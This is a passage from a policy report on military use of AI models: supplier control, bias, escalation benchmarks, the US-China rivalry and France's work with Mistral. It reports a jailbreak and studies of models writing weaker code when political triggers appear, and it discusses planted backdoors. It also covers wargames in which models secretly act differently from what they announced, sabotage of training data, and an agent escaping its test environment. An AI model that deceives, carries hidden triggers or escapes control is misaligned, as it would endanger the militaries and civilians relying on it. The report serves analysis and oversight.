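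Booz Allen tried a similar comparison with security work for American agencies, pairing tasks about China with the same tasks about Russia. It writes that the Chinese models refused every task about China and accepted every matching task about Russia. But its chart shows average refusal rates of 80% or less, so the pattern is probably real, though less uniform than Booz Allen describes.

Downloading a model removes the restrictions imposed by filters on the developer's servers, but not the refusals trained into the weights. The security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights and found that it still refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Users can often train such refusals out of an open-weight model, but with a closed model they have to negotiate with the developer to remove them.

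A supplier's rules can also be looser than the customer wants. According to the International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, European governments assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would follow NATO's principles for responsible use, but American policy has since moved away from them. A European army that still wants to apply those principles will have to build them into its own software and procedures.

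### Changes after the tests

The developer of a hosted model can replace it overnight and keep the same name. The change may be well meant. When Anthropic restored Fable in July, it added a safeguard that blocked Amazon's jailbreak but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. An army that had tested Fable in June would have had to test it again.

Gupta warns of a "soft kill switch", meaning that a supplier could slow a model down, make it less accurate or substitute an older version, and deny it. Gupta gives no example involving an AI model. The nearest recent case is Starshield, the military version of Starlink. In October 2026 Ukraine reported that its terminals had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to use drones to intercept Russian attacks, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. The cause remains disputed. Some Ukrainian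 and European officials suspected that Washington wanted to stop Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries. Musk wrote that the American government controlled Starshield, and Trump replied, "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026).

Ukrainian units noticed at once when their terminals failed, but a slightly worse model is much harder to detect because models often give different answers to the same question anyway. If the share of flawed answers rose from 19% to 27%, a ministry would need to grade roughly 400 answers from before the change and 400 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level.

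Trump's memorandum of June 2026 requires American agencies to prevent material changes to their AI models without government approval. Foreign customers have to get a similar promise into their own contracts, and keep a set of test questions that the supplier has never seen so they can detect changes. Keeping a copy of the model on the army's own servers protects it more firmly, because that copy changes only when the army installs a new version.

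### Advice in a crisis

Models also differ in the advice they give about using force. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI have tested this twice. The first test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), used 400 scenarios written by experts. In one, a state declares a border treaty void and must either accept the existing border or rush troops into the disputed area. Putting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

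Among the seven models, Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven showed some bias between countries, often recommending more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. One of the seven was Mixtral, from France's Mistral, so models from European developers can be biased too. Newer models have replaced all seven.

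The second test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 9,514 questions on nuclear policy to eight newer American and Chinese models, five times each. In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM. Both models are Chinese, so a model's nationality is a weak predictor of how cautious it is. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers.

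The country receiving the advice mattered more than the wording. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Claude was the exception, choosing them more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea. Some of these differences may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But they do not match the bias in the 2025 test, in which models often gave the United States more forceful advice than they gave China. An army that had corrected for that earlier bias might have made these differences larger.

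The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time, and on 24% of the questions the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A staff officer who asks once therefore learns little about what the model tends to recommend.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play out whole crises as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one.

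Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Only Gemini deliberately started an all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice because of the accident rule, though it had already chosen extreme actions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17% of its games without one.

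GPT-5.2 was in both 2026 tests and looks far more dangerous in Payne's. Part of the difference comes from counting nuclear use over whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. Even a 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 28% over a game. The rest probably comes from the setting, because Payne's models were playing to win against an opponent, while those in the CSIS test were answering isolated questions. Neither test included human players for comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, and the exact percentages may not apply to them.

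An army that relies on a foreign supplier has to test the system it will actually use, with scenarios that involve its own country and prompts like those its staff will write. A supplier's general assurance that a model is cautious does not show how the system will behave under those conditions.

### Slanted answers and weaker code

A more specific worry about Chinese models is that they might work less well for users whom Beijing dislikes. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, with and without irrelevant details about the customer. The answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time without such details, and 27.2% of the time when the code was supposedly for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek had probably not intended this. A model trained to treat certain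 names as undesirable may do worse work when those names appear in a prompt.

The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers for one of the 121 combinations CrowdStrike tried, so chance could explain some of the gap, though mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong had a similar effect. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to repeat the result. That attempt is also inconclusive, because its grading system judged about 85% of the code vulnerable even without political details, which left little room for an increase.

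When Booz Allen tested newer models in 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more vulnerabilities if it was told that the customer was an American government agency. Two other Chinese models showed increases of 20% and 5%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed none, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 18%. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi K2.5 also had the fewest vulnerabilities overall, fewer than Claude. Booz Allen found no backdoors. It could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, mostly because models refused the rest, and it has an interest in the subject because it sells security services to the American government.

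The evidence on still newer models concerns ordinary code quality. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026) used no political details. Claude Fable 5 completed the most tasks securely, while Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max took about twice as many steps and completed fewer securely. For an army that writes software with one of these Chinese models, common mistakes are probably a greater risk than political ones, and the same code review would catch many of both.

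Slanted answers are better documented. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7% in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all six Chinese models failed a ten-question test of views on Taiwan's sovereignty, and that two got every question wrong in both Chinese and English. An intelligence analyst who works from Chinese documents would therefore benefit from putting important questions to more than one model, in more than one language.

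Official results for newer models are scarce. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, complained in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. An experiment by the company CTGT suggests that the slant may not survive further training. CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the new model did not inherit the censorship. But CTGT tried only one pair of models and does not know why the censorship disappeared.

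A developer could also plant behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. Ordinary tests would miss it unless they reproduced those conditions. Albergotti writes that nobody has produced solid evidence of such a backdoor in a Chinese model. Any supplier, including an American one, could plant a backdoor, but open weights at least allow outsiders to look for it.

Few middle powers can do all this testing alone. The United States and nine other governments already share evaluation methods, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official. The official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. By contrast, the joint British-American assessment of Kimi K3 came out within days.

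### How exposed is NATO's Maven?

NATO's officers say that the alliance owns the servers and data centre on which its Maven runs. ThreatCluster's *NATO Integrates AI-Powered Solutions to Enhance Military Intelligence* (2026), a machine-written summary, places the system on Amazon's cloud instead. The officers are the better source, but the discrepancy matters because the Cloud Act could apply to a system run by Amazon. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre, NATO's security board has approved Maven for the alliance's classified network, but that approval does not by itself show who owns the machines.

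The models inside are less of a problem. If NATO runs its own copies of Mistral Small and Llama, neither developer can read the questions or alter the answers. A closed model could bring back both risks, depending on where it ran.

Palantir still writes the integrating software. In October 2026 its European head, Louis Mosley, told Reuters that neither Palantir nor the American government could "reach in and switch it off". Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu* (2026) notes that this is the company's assurance rather than an independent technical finding. Mosley also said that customers decide whether Palantir's employees help to run the system, and that any who do are security-cleared citizens of the customer's country.

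Germany had already ruled out buying Maven for itself. In April Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the country's cyber command, said that giving a company's staff access to national military data was "out of the question". France has not adopted Maven for its own forces either, and has developed a service called Arcadia. But both countries belong to NATO, whose headquarters uses Maven, so they still have to decide which of their data to put into it.

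According to Antena 3's *Țările europene din NATO vor să devină „suverane AI” față de SUA*, Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of modernising NATO's forces, said that as far as he knew Palantir had no competitor. For now he defines digital sovereignty as control over one's data and over who receives it. By that standard NATO's arrangement looks fairly good, provided its officers are right about the servers. But the standard leaves out Palantir's influence over how the software links records and presents them to a commander. NATO cannot remove that influence by changing the language model.

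### When allies share a model

Allies can work together more easily when they use the same system, but it can also lead them to make the same mistakes. Suppose two headquarters each use a model that misreads one report in twenty. If the errors are independent, both will misread about one report in 400. If they use the same model, both could misread as many as one in twenty, and each headquarters might take the other's agreement as confirmation.

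Using different models helps only if the models differ. In the CSIS nuclear test, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different advice on escalation, but only five pairs differed on how to respond to another state's nuclear programme. No pair differed on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons itself, and every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. That may well be good advice, but a South Korean planner who heard it from all eight models should not count it as eight independent opinions.

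Models with different names can have a common origin. The American company Cursor, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. Open weights also let Russia download models from the same families that NATO uses and test false reports on them until it finds ones the models classify as true.

Allies could reduce the risk by having an unrelated model read a sample of the same reports and a person review any disagreements. This would not catch errors in the records themselves, such as the outdated American file on the school in Minab.

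## What concentration does to rivalry between the United States and China

The United States and China are each other's only serious competitor in frontier AI. This could make their rivalry safer, since two governments can watch each other and bargain more easily than twenty. It could also make it more dangerous if each treats the other's progress as its own defeat. Trump took that view in November 2026 when he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

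### When a lead of months is worth having

The best American models are some months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The military value of that lead depends on how quickly armed forces can put a new model into use, and on whether their gains last after the other side catches up. The Pentagon took about half a year to replace Claude in Maven. At that pace, a six-month lead in summarising reports would be nearly gone by the time staff officers had the new model.

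Hackers can use a better model as soon as they get it, and the theft of data can't be undone. But the country that built the model does not automatically get the advantage. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, hackers apparently backed by the Chinese state used an American commercial product. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers' tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and independent analysts thought the novelty was in the coordination and number of attacks.

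The United States did benefit from the model being American. The hackers' requests ran through Anthropic's systems, so a team there could notice the campaign and disrupt it (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer could have seen the campaign. This is now realistic because the best open-weight models can sometimes break into weakly defended networks unaided.

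A lead in AI becomes a national advantage only when the developer withholds the model from the other side, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Defenders then probably get a longer-lasting benefit than attackers. If an American company fixes a flaw in May, it is still fixed when China has an equally good model in November. But a flaw that American spies save for later is useful only until someone else finds and fixes it.

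### The weaknesses in cryptography

Codebreaking may be the best example of how a short lead could matter for years. Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. Segal explains in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that a quantum computer could solve the problems behind the most common systems, and that experts expected such machines in perhaps five to ten years. Governments and companies have therefore developed "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics.

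AI has made the change more urgent. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks found with a preview of Mythos, neither of which affected a system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher.

The findings announced in December were more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the official American post-quantum standards. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI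 and, to a lesser extent, Google) had told the government about fast progress in this area. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Two competitors reached such results within months of each other, so a Chinese company might not be far behind. But even a brief lead could be very valuable, because intelligence agencies collect encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* calls this "harvest now, decrypt later". A state that could break a widely used encryption system for only three months might read years of stored messages, and the owners could not protect those messages by switching systems afterwards. If the attack needs a lot of computing power, China could steal the method and still be slower to use it, because the United States has an advantage in chips.

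The evidence on China's ability is mixed. A report by researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies designed to resist future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). This does not show that Chinese models can match the American results on the older systems. At a Chinese developer's event, Chen Libo, a security engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said Chinese models do well on clearly defined security tests but still lag in finding bugs in mature, widely used software, according to Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security*.

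The length of the dangerous period also depends on how fast everyone else changes their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own deadline forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Most organisations are slower. ITPro cites a report that only 27% of companies are on course to take the necessary precautions in good time.

### Guessing at unreleased models

The public did not learn about the findings for months. VandeHei also reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. American companies may therefore be able to do more than public tests show. American analysts currently have an easier task than Chinese analysts because they can download and test most of the leading Chinese models, though they cannot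 rule out a secret Chinese model.

Suppose Chinese analysts find that the best public American model is six months ahead of their own. If American companies hold new models back for one to eight months, the true lead is seven to fourteen months, and a cautious planner in Beijing will prepare for fourteen. A cautious planner in Washington will worry that China has stolen an American model or is hiding one of its own, and will assume a lead of less than six months. Both planners then have reason to hurry, the one in Beijing because China may be far behind and the one in Washington because the United States may be barely ahead.

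Partial disclosure can add to the confusion. On 2 December the NSA warned of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, while a joint statement by the NSA and two other bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". A security specialist told ITPro that the two statements addressed different questions, since the NSA's own warning concerned messages that must stay secret for many years. Segal notes that many people nonetheless concluded that current encryption was at risk, and that the price of bitcoin fell. Chinese intelligence officers presumably read such statements more carefully than the public does, but they still cannot tell whether the NSA spent the preceding months only preparing a warning or also reading other countries' messages.

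Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argues that if only a few foreign models can find and repair flaws, foreigners in effect decide when China can defend itself. European governments made much the same complaint after the June order.

There is good reason for secrecy, since publishing the methods would give them to China. American officials feared that China could steal the work and asked the companies to pause it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the joint statement appears to confirm that the two companies are still testing. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause makes sense if China is more likely to steal the results than to find them itself. But two companies found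 weaknesses separately, which suggests that others will too and favours continuing the work under tighter security.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival that fears falling behind can also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose basing deterrence on this threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower can attack without being destroyed in return.

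Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that races to build AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If the state loses control of the AI, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it might become able to find its rivals' nuclear submarines or shoot down their missiles, and so dominate them. Either way, its rivals have reason to disable the project before it is finished, so a government that expects sabotage gains little by racing. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position, whether or not either government says so.

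"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of escalating attacks, starting with spying on the developer's staff and messages. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or the weights so that the finished model performs poorly, much as the Stuxnet virus sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. The later steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the building, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Concentration makes these attacks easier because the largest training runs need a few enormous sites that satellites can see. Burying such a site would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

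Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to stay stable on its own. They want both sides to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race, but one with serious limits. Threatening sabotage risks military escalation, and sabotage would probably slow progress rather than stop it permanently. If developers protected their projects well against hackers and other saboteurs, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. This last problem is already visible in a mild form. Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened security around their most capable models to keep the cryptography findings safe. These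 measures are a sensible protection against theft, but they also make quiet sabotage harder, so the options left to a frightened rival are more violent.

A state would also struggle to know when to carry out the threat. A training run for a dangerous model looks much like one for the next commercial assistant, whereas everyone would notice a nuclear attack. Companies found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing general-purpose models before release, and outsiders knew nothing about them for months. A state that waited for proof of a dangerous project would probably act too late, but acting on suspicion could mean attacking a company that was building an ordinary commercial product.

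Covert sabotage is also a flawed deterrent because it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong in unpredictable ways, which gives saboteurs cover. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will not be deterred by it, and a government that wrongly suspects sabotage may retaliate for an attack that never happened. MAIM is a persuasive account of why each side might attack the other's projects, but a much less convincing reason to expect peace between them.

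### A mathematical model of the race

Competitors may also take risks with their own AI to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a simple model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

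Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, *µ*, determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by skipping precautions.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If both choose the same *s*, each wins half the time. Now suppose one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount *d*:

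- Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the gain is *dse*/*µ*.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an additional risk *d* of disaster, so the cost is *d*/2.

Neither team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), or complete safety if that is more than 1. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the probability falls to zero.

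With *n* teams, each wins one time in *n*, so it suffers the consequences of its own recklessness less often. The expected loss from cutting safety falls to *d*/*n*, while the gain stays the same. The equilibrium becomes *s* = *µ*/*en*. In the example where *µ* and *e* are 1, adding a third team raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%.

Better information can raise the danger too. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and only weak ones take large risks. But suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*. It will do so if it still prefers the result to letting the leader win, which it values at *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *Δ*/*e* without being overtaken. If *e* is 1 and the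 lead is only 0.1, the leader chooses *s* = 0.1, and the probability of disaster is 90%.

For *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

However, an extra team can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that has no need to take risks. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 4, a third team lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7% to 3.1%. When *µ* and *e* are both low, a race can also be safer if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

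The teams that build AI are mostly companies, so the model supports having only two producer states less than it first appears to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the number of teams closer to ten than to two. Governments could reduce that number by merging companies into national projects, but those projects might also be more hostile to each other. A third producer state could add one team or several.

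American export controls may affect both terms of the formula *Δ*/*e*. By slowing China, they may widen the American lead (*Δ*) and allow American companies to be more careful. They may also increase enmity (*e*), and if both terms rise by half, the leader's safety stays the same.

The model's numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, because several of its assumptions fit the real rivalry poorly. It has a single finish line and one winner, whereas armed forces gain something from each new generation of AI models. It treats each team's capabilities as independent of the others', although Chinese developers learn from American ones, including by training on their AI models' answers. It assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once and that precautions only slow it down. In practice, a company can stop and retest, and its military customers may demand reliability. The model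 also leaves out theft, sabotage and enforceable agreements.

The result about information concerns knowledge of who is ahead, not inspections that show how carefully a rival is working. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could build trust and agree to take more safety precautions than they would in equilibrium, but warn that secrecy can hinder this.

### Do American restrictions strengthen China?

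After the June order, Rasser and Khan both argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models push customers towards Chinese ones. Chinese buyers have also moved away from American chips. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own, though he thought they were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

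The argument works better against restrictions on allies than against restrictions on China. A Japanese company that loses access to Fable can download Kimi K3 the same day, so Washington gains little. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips has to train its models on worse ones. Chip restrictions can therefore slow Chinese AI now, even if they encourage Chinese chipmakers in the long run.

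Extra foreign users probably do little directly for China's military strength, since many of them download its models without paying. A more immediate problem for the United States may be that it sees less of what hackers are doing. Frudd reports that Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. That is wrong about the 2025 campaign, but the more attackers use downloaded models, the less often an American company will be able to raise the alarm. Blocking Chinese spies from Claude can therefore make their attacks harder to detect, though that is not a reason to let them use it freely.

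### Can two states agree more easily?

An agreement between just the United States and China to limit military AI would cover nearly all frontier developers, and both governments have shown that they can make their companies obey. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, SCMP reported. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold the next round by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

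Before their September meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for keeping it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump said afterwards that the United States would not share its advances because it was far ahead. He added that AI had taken up little of the talks, and that much of that time had been spent on his decision to rename it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

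The incident channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. If a Chinese AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into an American power company, a call from Beijing might stop Washington from retaliating. But the two governments did not define an incident when they announced the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By sharing such methods, the two sides could learn something about each other's precautions without revealing their strongest models.

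The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems.

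In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more, but he did not say whether a human must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

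A loose version of the rule would require little. Senior commanders approved the American strikes on Iran, so humans were involved even on the day of the strike on the school in Minab. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A useful rule would have to specify what the human must check and how much time they must have to do it. This would slow operations, and Liao says the PLA wants AI in order to act faster than its adversaries. The Pentagon is expanding its use of AI and drones too, and Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

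Negotiation is simpler with only two parties, but each still needs a way to verify that the other is complying. Satellite images can show how many missile silos and data centres a country has, but not whether a commander read a file before approving a strike, or what an unreleased model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's computers and report only whether the rival had kept its promises, though they call this speculative.

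Warnings about shared dangers need less trust, because each side can act on them without inspecting the other. The weaknesses in cryptography would have suited the new channel, since Chinese banks and companies also use the internet. Telling Beijing early would have helped protect them, but it would also have shown Chinese codebreakers where to look. In his account of the months of private discussion, VandeHei mentions only American companies and agencies.

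## Which middle powers have military models of their own

France, South Korea and Israel have the best-documented programmes to give their armed forces nationally controlled language models. French staff already use several. South Korea's defence ministry announced its plan in September 2026 and has yet to do most of the work. Israel's signals intelligence agency has trained a model to understand Arabic.

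A government that wants a "sovereign" military model usually wants it to be about as good as its rivals' models and closed, meaning that no foreigner can obtain it or switch it off. A model can be closed in two ways. The developer may keep the weights from everyone, including the ministry, or give the ministry a private copy and withhold the weights from everyone else. A private copy protects the ministry much better, because it keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind. The Pentagon had something close to a private copy with Claude Gov.

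### France's agreement with Mistral

In January 2025 Sébastien Lecornu, then France's armed forces minister, announced that Mistral would work with AMIAD, the ministry's agency for defence AI. AMIAD had 115 specialists, and Lecornu thought it would be "stupid" for them to duplicate Mistral's research, according to Numerama's *L'armée française mise sur Mistral pour se renforcer dans l'IA*. He wanted the ministry to rely on Mistral as it relies on Dassault for aircraft and Naval Group for ships. A cooperation agreement followed in March 2025 and a three-year framework agreement in December. Its value is not public.

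A framework agreement sets the terms on which public bodies can later place orders, so it does not show how much anyone has bought. The French armed forces ministry's agreement with Mistral AI is open to the armed forces and to bodies under the ministry's authority, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service. Marchandon reports in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that Mistral said its products would run on "France's own infrastructure" and that it would train its models further on defence data.

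Mistral owns the original models. Neither Mistral nor the ministry has said publicly who will own the versions trained on military data. If those versions run on the ministry's computers, Mistral cannot read the ministry's questions or switch the models off. The ministry will still need Mistral for the next model, much as the Pentagon needed Anthropic.

France has some advantages over a foreign customer, since Mistral is subject to French law and has good commercial reasons to keep the French government happy. But France has no comparable second company. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, it could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI. If Mistral failed or fell far behind, the French ministry would have to choose among foreign models. Mistral raised 3 billion euros in September 2026 at a valuation of more than 21 billion, according to Alliancy's *Avec Mistral Large 4, Mistral AI mise sur l'open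 weight*. That is little more than a hundredth of Anthropic's valuation.

The uses named so far are mostly office work. The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI* lists transcription, translation, document analysis and improving the ministry's own models. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* adds reading captured documents and searching maintenance manuals, but says it inferred these uses from Mistral's products.

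By October 2026 the list of uses had grown more military. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with an AMIAD technical official, mentions drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, an experimental combat unit of robots. AMIAD and Mistral are also jointly researching robotics and embedded systems, according to Mistral (2026). An embedded model runs on a computer inside the vehicle or weapon, so it keeps working when the enemy jams the radio link.

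Mistral has a separate partnership with Helsing, a German company founded in 2021 that makes software for weapons, military vehicles and operational planning. In 2025 the two agreed to build AI models into defence platforms. IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* reports that they want to improve decision-making, awareness of surroundings and communication between machines and their operators. The companies say Helsing's software already runs in drones in Ukraine, but that does not mean those drones use a Mistral model.

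### What French staff already use

The French ministry's most widely used AI service, GenIAl, is older than the framework agreement. A ministry team launched the chatbot, which has tools for translation and summaries, in December 2024. It runs on the ministry's internal network, and more than 100,000 people had used it by the end of 2025. According to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*, the team built it in-house to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors. GenIAl uses open-weight models, which the team replaces regularly. When the agreement was announced, neither Mistral nor the ministry would say whether GenIAl would also use Mistral's closed models.

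Judging by GenIAl, an army can gain considerable independence without a national model, because the ministry controls the computers, the data and the choice of model, and can replace one set of published weights with another. The number of users shows that staff find the service worth trying, but is weak evidence of how much they rely on it.

The French Army also has Berthier, a language model for staff officers. It summarises information, extracts operational details and helps officers prepare courses of action, while commanders make the decisions, according to Mediafax's *Exerciții NATO*. The army describes Berthier as its own model, but that could also mean a published model it has adapted.

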